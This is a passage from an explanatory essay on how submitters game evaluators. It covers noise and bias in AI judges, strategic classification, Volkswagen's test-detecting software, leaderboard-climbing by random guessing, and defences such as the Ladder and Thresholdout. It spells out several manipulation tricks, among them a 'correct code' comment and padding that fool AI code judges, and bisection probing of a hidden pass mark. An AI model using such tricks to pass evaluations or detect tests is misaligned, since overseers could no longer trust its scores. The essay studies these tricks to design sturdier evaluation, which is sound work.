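Yagubyan asked the two models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the pairs, but on more than a quarter of the pairs, over 20% of its verdicts went against the majority. At temperature 0, the average fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. These figures may overstate how random AI judges usually are. The answers in each pair were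 deliberately close in quality, both models were already old, and Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some reversals may reflect sensitivity to order.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remaining randomness at temperature 0 to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A provider's server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The same submission may therefore get a different verdict because the server is busier.

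Thinking Machines Lab showed how to make the order of the additions independent of the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building this method into SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. An organisation that runs its own AI judge can now make it fully repeatable, but one that rents a judge over the internet depends on the provider to do so.

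Two measurements suggest that AI judges often repeat about 90% of their individual verdicts on questions with fairly definite answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), AI marking of 1,151 physics questions at temperature 0 gave 89% to 93% of them the same mark on all five runs. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions with lists as answers, an AI judge scored 9,045 items five times at temperature 0.7 and gave 86% to 90% of them the same score every time. Repeatability can be far lower on other tasks. In *Rating Roulette*, AI judges' ratings of generated text were almost arbitrary in the worst case.

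The remaining variation matters more to some submitters than to others. In *ListQA*, each tested model's average score changed by at most 0.0017 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between runs, because the changes on individual items mostly cancelled out. A company that enters a model in such a benchmark therefore gains almost nothing from a rerun, whereas a student with one borderline answer might pass as a result of one.

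Near-perfect repeatability removes most, but not all, of the resubmission gap. With noise of standard deviation 1, the gap in the running example is still 1.5 points, or 2.8 if attempts are free and almost instant.

### Buying repeatability by averaging

An evaluator can also reduce noise by judging each item several times and averaging the scores. The average of *n* independent evaluations has noise with standard deviation *σ*/√*n*, and the resubmission gap shrinks in the same proportion. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 5 for a single evaluation and the original break-even point of 7%, the results are:

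| Evaluations per attempt | Standard deviation of the average | Weak item's chance per attempt | De facto threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11.5% | 62.6 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.5% | 64.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.8% | 66.3 |
| 25 | 1 | practically 0 | 68.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | practically 0 | 69.3 |

Two evaluations are enough to deter the weak item's submitter. After that, progress is slow because halving the gap takes four times as many evaluations. Human reviewing soon becomes too expensive, which fits the earlier finding that conferences rarely benefit from more than three reviews per paper, though an AI judge may be cheap enough to run 25 times.

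When the verdict is a choice instead of a score, the evaluator can take a majority vote. In Yagubyan's experiment, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Averaged over all questions, reaching 90% took about 3 trials and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract can give the impression that 15 trials are enough for 95% on these questions. If a judge prefers one answer only 55% of the time, the evaluator needs about 270 trials for a 95% chance that this answer wins the vote.

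Setting the temperature to 0, storing the first verdict and using sticky noise take much less computation than averaging, since each needs only one evaluation. But they preserve whatever error that evaluation contained, while averaging reduces it. This matters when a submitter edits the item, because if noise depends on the exact text, every edit can bring a new error with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 25 independent draws for each version reduces that standard deviation to 1.

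But repeated runs of the same AI judge aren't fully independent. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between runs accounted for only 7.8% of the variation in scores. Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 16.7%, and their differing reactions to particular essays for another 14.3%. Both remain no matter how many times one judge grades an essay. Averaging scores from several judges can reduce them if the judges don't share the same biases.

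Sunkavalli concludes that repetition "sharpens a biased number". On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best AI judge's scores differed more from the human scores than two trained human raters' scores differed from each other.

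## How submitters exploit a consistent bias

Averaging repeated scores or storing the first verdict removes an evaluator's noise but not its bias. In the running example, an evaluator without noise always gives the weak item 64, below the pass mark of 70. Adding the 8-point surface feature raises the score to 72, so the item always passes.

Noise makes the trick less reliable. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the item with the feature fails whenever noise lowers its score by more than 2 points, so it passes about 66% of the time. With a consistent evaluator, a submitter who has found the fault can get the same item passed every time.

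Noise protects the evaluator in this way only if submitters can't try again. With the feature, the weak item has a 96% chance of passing within three attempts. The table shows the de facto threshold for the earlier values of the reward and the discount factor (*V* = 5 and *η* = 0.7):

| | Weak item's chance per attempt, without the feature | With the feature | De facto threshold, without the feature | With the feature |
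|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 100% | 70 | 62 |
| Noise of standard deviation 5 | 11.5% | 66% | 62.6 | 54.6 |

The bonus lowers the effective threshold by 8 points, and the noise lowers it by another 7.4. Noise doesn't protect an evaluator that allows unlimited resubmission, because submitters can combine the feature with retries.

When everyone has a single attempt, noise weakens the incentive for borderline submitters to add the feature, but creates a smaller incentive for people whose items deserve to pass anyway. Without noise, the feature raises the weak item's chance of passing from 0 to 100%, so adding it is worth almost as much to its submitter as acceptance itself. With noise, the chance rises by only 54 percentage points. An item of quality 76 gains nothing from the feature without noise, but gains 11 percentage points with noise.

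### Published rules and costly responses

An evaluator that can see the feature and knows the size of the bonus can subtract 8 points. This is harder when the feature is also evidence of quality. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the number of books in a child's home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. An admissions program trained on past data would favor applicants with more books at home, and parents who knew this could buy many books and leave them unread.

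Hardt and colleagues' model is a game with two moves. The evaluator publishes a rule, and each submitter then decides whether to change the item, at a cost, before the evaluator judges it. The evaluator's goal is to judge the original items correctly. Acceptance counts as +1 for the submitter and rejection as −1, so a submitter who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by being accepted, and makes the lowest-cost sufficient change if it costs less than that.

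Suppose each item has a single score, and the submitter gains 100 if the item is accepted but loses 10 for each faked point. The evaluator wants to accept every item with an honest score above 70.

1. The evaluator publishes a pass mark *s*.
2. A submitter with an honest score *x* below *s* can buy the missing points for 10(*s* − *x*).
3. The purchase is worthwhile if 10(*s* − *x*) < 100, which means *x* > *s* − 10.

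With a pass mark of 70, everything above 60 gets in, so the evaluator has to raise the mark to 80. More generally, if acceptance is worth *v* and each faked point costs *k*, the pass mark has to be *v*/*k* points above the true standard. If *v* doubles or *k* halves, the necessary increase doubles from 10 points to 20. When faked points are free and unlimited, no pass mark is high enough. The bonus in the running example is nearly free but can't exceed 8 points, so a pass mark of 78 would be enough. Once submitters have the feature, they can gain more points only by improving the item.

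A rule set this way depends on a good estimate of the cost of gaming. If the evaluator sets the mark at 80 but faked points cost only 5 each, items with honest scores between 60 and 70 get in. If faked points cost 20 each, the evaluator shuts out good items with honest scores between 70 and 75.

With many features, Hardt and colleagues find that the evaluator can do nearly as well as possible if the costs of changing an item are "separable", meaning roughly that they depend on the version the submitter ends up with, regardless of the starting point. The rule then accepts items whose features would be hard enough to acquire. They tested this approach on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They estimated that a spammer would lose little by changing the number of words but a lot by removing a web link, because the message would no longer serve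 its purpose. Their filter was more accurate than a standard one after even a small amount of gaming, including when these estimates were substantially wrong. The gaming was simulated, though, and real spammers might have found changes that the model left out.

Hardt and colleagues prove that without such a cost structure, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable in general, unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding rules that are merely better than all similar ones, under another standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

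### Who pays for the higher pass mark

With a pass mark of 80, the evaluator in the one-score example makes no mistakes, because it accepts everyone above 70 and nobody else. But submitters with honest scores between 70 and 80 have to fake points to get the acceptance they already deserve. Someone at 79 loses 10 by faking, while someone at 72 loses 80, which is most of what acceptance is worth. Unqualified submitters lose nothing because they don't try to fake a passing score.

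Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define "social burden" as the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. They prove, for a broad class of cost functions, that any rule more accurate than the one an evaluator would choose if it ignored gaming also imposes a greater burden. An evaluator concerned only with accuracy therefore chooses the most burdensome rule worth considering. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden and often choosing a pass mark between those two rules, such as 75 in this example. That mark is less accurate because it lets in items between 65 and 70.

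The burden is also unequal when some honest submitters face higher costs. Suppose that each point costs group A 10 and group B 20, perhaps because members of group B have less money for coaching, and that members of group B can therefore afford at most 5 points. With a pass mark of 80, those with honest scores between 70 and 75 drop out even though they are qualified, and those between 75 and 80 pay twice as much as members of group A with the same scores. A pass mark of 75 would admit every qualified member of group B, but it would also admit unqualified members of group A with scores as low as 65. Any mark in between causes both errors. At 78, for example, the evaluator accepts unqualified members of group A with scores between 68 and 70 and loses qualified members of group B with scores between 70 and 73.

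Milli and colleagues show that if one group's costs are *κ* times the other's and their qualified members are otherwise alike, the difference in burden is (*κ* − 1) times the burden on the lower-cost group. This difference grows as the pass mark rises. If qualified scores range evenly from 70 to 80, a pass mark of 75 imposes an average burden of 12.5 on group A and 25 on group B. Raising the pass mark to 80 increases these burdens to 50 and 100, which quadruples the gap.

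Groups can also face different burdens even when their costs are the same. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raises its cutoff to protect itself against gaming therefore adds more to the burden on reliable Black borrowers than on reliable white borrowers. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of raising a score, so their study doesn't show the size of the extra burden in dollars.

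Milli and colleagues describe concurrent work in which subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs could leave everyone worse off.

An evaluator can also wait before raising its pass mark, since submitters rarely know right away how to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups for gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the mark gradually as such knowledge spreads. Submitters can also learn about the rule from the verdicts they receive, as the next section explains.

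### Volkswagen and the fixed emissions test

Raising the pass mark does not stop a submitter who can easily fake almost any score. Regulators used to certify a car's exhaust emissions only in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Using the same schedule for every car makes the results repeatable and comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise.

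In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully only during tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

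Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same reassuring result each time. A stricter limit would have done little good, as long as the controls could meet it during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and another 5 to 20 times. The European Union has required on-road tests for new car models since 2017.

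The laboratory test was repeatable but far from invariant. Whether a car passed depended on how it behaved under one recognisable set of conditions, although the certificate was supposed to cover driving in general.

### Measured biases of AI judges

To measure an AI judge's bias, researchers have to separate it from the judge's noise. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this for any AI judge that compares pairs of answers. The judge chooses the better answer, then judges the identical pair again. It also judges a version of the pair in which another model has rewritten one answer without making it more or less correct. The rewrite might add padding, an emotional tone or a fake citation. If the judge changes its choice more often after the rewrite than on the identical pair, the difference is due to bias.

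The judges tested were 2024 models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On factual questions, Claude 3.5 repeated its verdict on identical pairs 99.9% of the time, but kept it only 66% of the time after a rewrite added emotion. Emotion usually counted against an answer, so a submitter would have gained by removing it. Fake citations, a more obvious way to cheat, had a large effect on ChatGPT on more open-ended questions, where the share of verdicts it kept fell from 90.6% to 66.2%. Claude 3.5's share fell only from 91.5% to 86.5%, barely more than the judge's own noise.

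Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether AI judges could tell correct programs from wrong ones without running them. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from beginners' contests, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each. They then made six kinds of change that had no effect on what the programs did:

- a comment attributing the code to an expert
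- a comment attributing it to a beginner
- a comment consisting of the words "correct code"
- comments describing the wrong task
- long random names for the variables
- an extra function that the program never used

Comments describing the wrong task did the most harm to correct programs. With such comments, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of the correct Java programs instead of 86.5%, a fall of 26.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 25.1% instead of 54.8%, a fall of 29.7 points. This bias can hurt an honest programmer whose comments are out of date, but no submitter would exploit it on purpose. The two-word comment "correct code" is the better example of gaming. The table shows its effect on the Java programs:

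| Judge | Wrong programs accepted, original | With the comment | Correct programs accepted, original | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 49.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.8% | 42.0% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.2% | 34.5% | 61.7% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 42.0% | 54.8% | 79.9% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the comment more than doubled a wrong program's chance of acceptance. It helped correct programs almost as much, so the gap between correct and wrong ones hardly changed (46.5 points before and 44.8 after). The comment worked much like the 8-point bonus in the running example. If every submitter used it, the judge would accept more programs but still distinguish correct ones from wrong ones about as well as before. If only some submitters used it, honest programmers would lose out, because their correct code would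 pass less often than the same code with a boast at the top.

Padding also helped wrong programs pass. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 36.5% of the wrong Python programs in their original form and 55.1% after Moon and colleagues made them about four times as long by adding six unused functions.

Moon and colleagues tried to reduce the biases by asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. The effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong Python programs shrank from 11.7 points to 6.7, but Gemini's average accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to about 67%. Running a program on good tests would make its comments irrelevant, but the study concerned situations where no such tests exist.

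Much stronger models have since replaced all the judges in this study. A two-word comment may not mislead current models, but they may have other weaknesses. As described earlier, leading models from early 2026 still changed some verdicts when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of two answers.

### Rules that reward real improvement

Some responses to a published rule make the item better, though Hardt and colleagues treat them all as gaming. A student who studies harder because of an exam is doing what the teacher wanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can design a rule that makes real improvement the best response.

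Their main example is a course with a test and homework. A student has a limited amount of effort to divide between studying, cheating on the test and copying the homework. Suppose that one hour of effort adds the following points:

| Activity | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying the homework | 0 | 3 |

An hour of cheating raises a student's score on either the test or the homework by more than an hour of studying does. But if the test and the homework each count for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade. A teacher who graded only the test would encourage students to cheat.

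Balancing the weights doesn't always work. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points instead of 3, a student could replace each hour of studying with 0.4 hours of cheating on the test and 0.4 hours of copying. Both scores would stay the same, and the student would have 0.2 hours left to raise them further. No weighting can make studying worthwhile in that case. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no more complicated rule can either, provided it never penalises a higher score. More generally, if any such rule can induce a given pattern of effort, a simple weighted sum can too.

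A review site could use the same approach by ranking restaurants on both their reviews and their visitor numbers. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or for people to check in at its address, but better food improves both measures. Combining them therefore makes cooking well more attractive than faking either one.

This reply to the worry about gaming works only when improvement is productive enough compared with cheating, and the evaluator must know roughly how productive each is. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* examines cases where submitters don't fully know the rule or what causes what, and finds that designing a suitable rule can be computationally difficult even when they know both. In the running example, the surface feature adds 8 points for almost no effort and has no value, so the evaluator should stop rewarding it.

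### Giving manipulable features less weight

Sometimes a feature is easy to manipulate but too informative to ignore. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that an evaluator should use such a feature but give it less weight than the data seem to justify.

In their model, a submitter has a natural score *η*, which the evaluator wants to know, and a gaming ability *γ*. The evaluator sees only the manipulated score *x* and gives a rating of *βx* plus a constant, where *β* is the weight on the score. Submitters game more when the score matters more, so

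*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the evaluator could subtract the same amount from every score. The trouble is that some submitters game more than others, and the evaluator can't tell a high natural score from a skilfully inflated one.

Take the case where *m* = 1, and *η* and *γ* are unrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The rating is *βη* + *β*²*γ*, so its error is *β*²*γ* − (1 − *β*)*η*. The average squared error is therefore

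(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the cost of giving the score too little weight, and the second is the damage from gaming. Three ways of choosing the weight give different results:

| How the evaluator chooses the weight | Weight *β* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses data from before anyone gamed the score | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps updating to fit current data until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.317 |
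| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.289 |

The naive evaluator has an error of 1, the same as one that ignores the score. Updating the weight removes most of this error, and committing to a lower weight cuts the remainder by about 9%. Lowering the weight slightly helps because it discourages gaming and makes the scores more informative, while the harm from underusing them is very small at first.

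Commitment matters because the evaluator will be tempted to go back on its choice. Once submitters have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores contain less gaming, and the most accurate weight for those scores is 0.74. If submitters expect the evaluator to switch to 0.74, they will game more, and the advantage of the lower weight disappears. A bank with many competitors faces the same problem, because deliberately underusing credit scores puts it at a disadvantage to its rivals and has little influence on how much borrowers manipulate their scores. Frankel and Kartik's advice therefore suits a dominant search engine or a government agency better than one bank or college among many.

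When an evaluator uses several features, the results suggest reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A lender would then rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on the share of available credit in use, if the history is harder to change. Dropping a feature can also make sense when it heavily burdens honest people and adds little accuracy. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that stops requiring standardised test scores because applicants may have to spend hundreds of dollars to provide them.

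The advice can reverse if gaming ability is valuable in itself. Skill at preparing for a test may predict how well a student will prepare for later courses, and an employer may want the extra output that workers produce when judged on it. An evaluator that cares enough about these benefits should give the score more weight than the updating process would. Otherwise, it has to accept a somewhat cruder rule in exchange for less gaming. It could also keep the rule secret or randomise it, which a later section covers.

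## What repeated verdicts reveal to the submitter

Even when the evaluator has no memory, the submitter can record its verdicts. A submitter who uses earlier verdicts to choose the next item can learn much more about the rule than one who tries again without using them.

Suppose a noiseless evaluator has a secret pass mark of 70. The submitter knows only that the mark is between 0 and 100, and can produce an item with any score, such as by adding faked points.

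1. An item at 50 fails, so the mark is above 50.
2. An item at 75 passes, so the mark is between 50 and 75.
3. An item at 62.5 fails, so the mark is between 62.5 and 75.

This method, called bisection, halves the remaining range with each attempt. After ten attempts the range is 100/2¹⁰, or about 0.1 points. If each faked point costs 10, as in the earlier example, the submitter then wastes at most about 1 on unnecessary points. A person with a single item would stop at the first pass, so this precision is mainly useful to people who submit many items or sell advice to others.

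Noise makes each verdict less informative. With a standard deviation of 5, an item one point below the pass mark passes 42% of the time, compared with 58% for an item one point above it. The submitter would have to submit the same item more than 100 times to tell with 95% confidence which side of the mark it is on. Large effects are still easy to find. The 8-point surface feature raises the weak item's pass rate from 11.5% to 66%, which a submitter would notice after a handful of attempts with and without it.

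### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

An evaluator that reports a numerical score reveals more than one that only passes or fails. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants a set of test items and keeps the correct labels hidden. Entrants submit a list of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows how each list scores on part of the test set. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how an entrant could climb such a leaderboard without looking at the data. For questions with two possible answers, the method is:

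1. Submit *k* lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each test item, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

If the leaderboard uses *n* = 4,000 labels, a random list scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points. The lists that score above 50% are right slightly more often than chance, by about 0.6 points on average. The majority vote combines these small advantages into a large one. Blum and Hardt prove that its lead over chance grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so four times as many submissions roughly double the lead. A normal approximation gives these expected scores for *n* = 4,000:

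| Random submissions *k* | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 52.2% | 55.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Extra attempts help an entrant mainly because they can learn from earlier verdicts. Hoping for a lucky list would gain them very little. What they gain by learning doesn't carry over to data outside the leaderboard. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the winning list did no better than chance on another 8,000 labels that the leaderboard didn't use.

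The scoring program in this example is repeatable, and it is unbiased for any list that the entrant writes before seeing a score. The bias appears only because the final list depends on earlier scores. Rounding the scores doesn't help much, since the attack works as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points here. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which is much finer than that.

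### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives the evaluator a memory. It stores the lowest error rate it has reported so far and compares each new submission with it:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this is lower than the stored rate by more than a set margin *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η*, then store and report the result.
3. Otherwise, report the stored rate again.

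Suppose the stored rate is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01. Submissions with error rates of 0.294 and 0.45 both get the reply 0.30. A submission with an error rate of 0.284 gets the reply 0.28, which becomes the new stored rate.

Blum and Hardt measure the Ladder by its leaderboard error, the largest gap at any time between the reported rate and the true error rate of the best submission so far. With a suitable margin, this is very likely to be at most a constant times

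(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, *k*, appears only inside the logarithm, so it has little effect on the bound. If the constant is 1, the bound for a test set of *n* = 4,000 labels is about 0.16 with a thousand submissions and 0.18 with a million. An error of 16 percentage points would make a leaderboard useless, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger test sets. With a million labels and a thousand submissions, the bound is below 0.03. No method can reduce the worst-case error below a constant times √(log(*k*)/*n*).

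Storing the rate keeps *k* inside the logarithm. Because every new report must beat the previous one by the margin, the Ladder can report at most about 1/*η* improvements, however many submissions arrive. Every other submission gets a reply the submitter already knows. With a margin of 0.01, Blum and Hardt's counting argument shows that about 1,900 bits are enough to describe any history of a thousand submissions. Reporting every score in full could take about 12,000 bits, and that figure would grow in proportion to the number of submissions. A memoryless evaluator can't withhold scores in this way because it has no previous best to compare them with.

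The voting attack therefore yields less and less information. Each time a random list beats the stored rate, the next one is less likely to do so, and only about log *k* of *k* lists get a useful reply. Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin using a statistical test. Even after they adapted the attack to this version, the error in the reported score was no larger than that of the luckiest of *k* random lists.

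Honest entrants lose some feedback about small improvements, but the rankings barely change. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. In the top ten of the final ranking, only the sixth and eighth places swapped.

One of the Ladder's two remaining weaknesses is that its memory works only if the organizer knows who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest storing a rate for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, so that extra accounts give no advantage.

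The other weakness is that an entrant can manufacture improvements. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) considers an entrant who already knows the answers to some easy items, gets many of them wrong at first, and corrects a few at a time. Each correction triggers a new report, which also reveals how well the entrant's random guesses on the other items did. Hardt's remedy is to add noise to both the comparison and the reported rate. Ignoring logarithms, the guaranteed error then shrinks as *n*^(−2/5) instead of *n*^(−1/3), so halving it takes about 5.7 times as many labels instead of 8. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n* removed most of the benefit of the voting attack. With 4,000 labels, that standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points, a considerable loss of precision for a close contest.

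### The reusable holdout

Researchers face a similar problem when they check their own work. They often set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test a model built on the rest, the training set. If they check many models and use the results to choose the next one, the holdout gradually stops being an independent test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a program called Thresholdout that stands between the researcher and the holdout:

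1. The researcher submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on both the training set and the holdout.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, the program returns the training figure. It adds a little noise to the threshold so that the researcher can't locate it exactly.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout figure plus noise and deducts one from a budget.
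4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

A researcher whose models work equally well on the training set and the holdout learns only that the figures agree, which reveals very little about the holdout. The program can therefore answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them expose a mismatch. The number of mismatches it can allow grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size.

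Thresholdout needs both its noise and its memory, which takes the form of a budget. Without the budget, a researcher could ask the same question repeatedly and average away the noise. Sticky noise was Diffix's attempt to solve this problem. If Thresholdout added no noise, each mismatch would reveal an exact holdout figure. The Ladder needs no noise because it reports only the best result so far, whereas Thresholdout must also give useful answers about models that are no improvement.

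Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on random data in which no attribute had any connection to the labels. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 attributes. Their simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined them into a model. The model scored over 63% on an ordinary holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 percentage points, reported an accuracy within about 4 points of the true one. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the labels, the analyst still found a good model.

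### What happens in real competitions

These attacks show that a repeatable leaderboard can mislead, but ordinary competitors seem to do little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It compared scores on the public leaderboard with scores on separate labels that Kaggle used only for the final ranking. If competitors had fitted their models to the quirks of the public labels, their public scores should have been noticeably better than their final scores.

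In most competitions, the public and final scores matched closely. Even among the top submissions, the possible effect was usually below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had another likely cause. Some had tiny test sets (one had 209 public and 209 final labels), and in others the organisers hadn't divided the data at random. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes a similar result for ImageNet, a heavily reused set of labelled photographs, where models ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected images.

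Blum and Hardt had suggested a reason for this before the Kaggle study appeared. An analyst who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one in effect follows the Ladder voluntarily. Kaggle's competitors also had little reason to attack the public leaderboard, because the prizes depended on the other labels. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends that all contests do the same and rank entrants only on examples for which they have never received a score. The Kaggle evidence is therefore reassuring about honest reuse, but we can infer little from it about a leaderboard whose public score is itself the prize.

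Two newer studies looked at hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model, such as the learning rate. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of searches, searching too hard on the same validation data did no harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the usual rule against choosing settings by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings in each run. Tuning on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than other sources of chance variation. The rankings barely changed when they tuned every model this way.

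The result depends on everyone having the same opportunity to tune on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues stress that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data. They cite work in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mainly criticizes unequal access to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. The site shows users answers from two anonymous AI models, asks which is better, and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. It let companies privately test several unreleased variants of a model and publish a score only for the one they released.

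From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 with the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images included. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

A company that tests many variants can benefit from luck, because the variant with the highest score has probably received favourable votes. To measure this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

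A company can also learn from the votes and the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Questions often recurred, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. When 70% of a model's fine-tuning data came from the site, its win rate against a fixed opponent on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to that kind of question.

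The site's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It replied that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error. It also objected that the win-rate experiment used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of the site's human voters. According to its analysis, private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the advantage fades as new users vote. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

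The operators are right that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, their technical reply, distinguishes choosing a better variant from choosing a lucky one, and argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The effect of luck is probably modest but not negligible. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. At that level, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes per variant would reduce this excess, which may explain much of the difference from the operators' figure.

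New votes reduce the effect of a lucky score, but they don't correct a bias that new voters share with earlier ones. If voters like long or flattering answers, a company can use private tests to find the variant that pleases them most, and that variant will keep its advantage as votes accumulate. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the leaderboard is supposed to measure what voters like or how good a model is overall.

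Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting the number of private tests. Arena instead chose to warn readers that a score may reflect luck. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models.

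## Randomizing or hiding the grading rule

A submitter who has learned a fixed grading rule can exploit its faults every time. An evaluator can make this harder by keeping the rule secret, or by publishing several possible rules and choosing among them at random. The evaluator still grades every item, unlike under the random inspections in the next section, but the submitter can't be sure which rule will apply.

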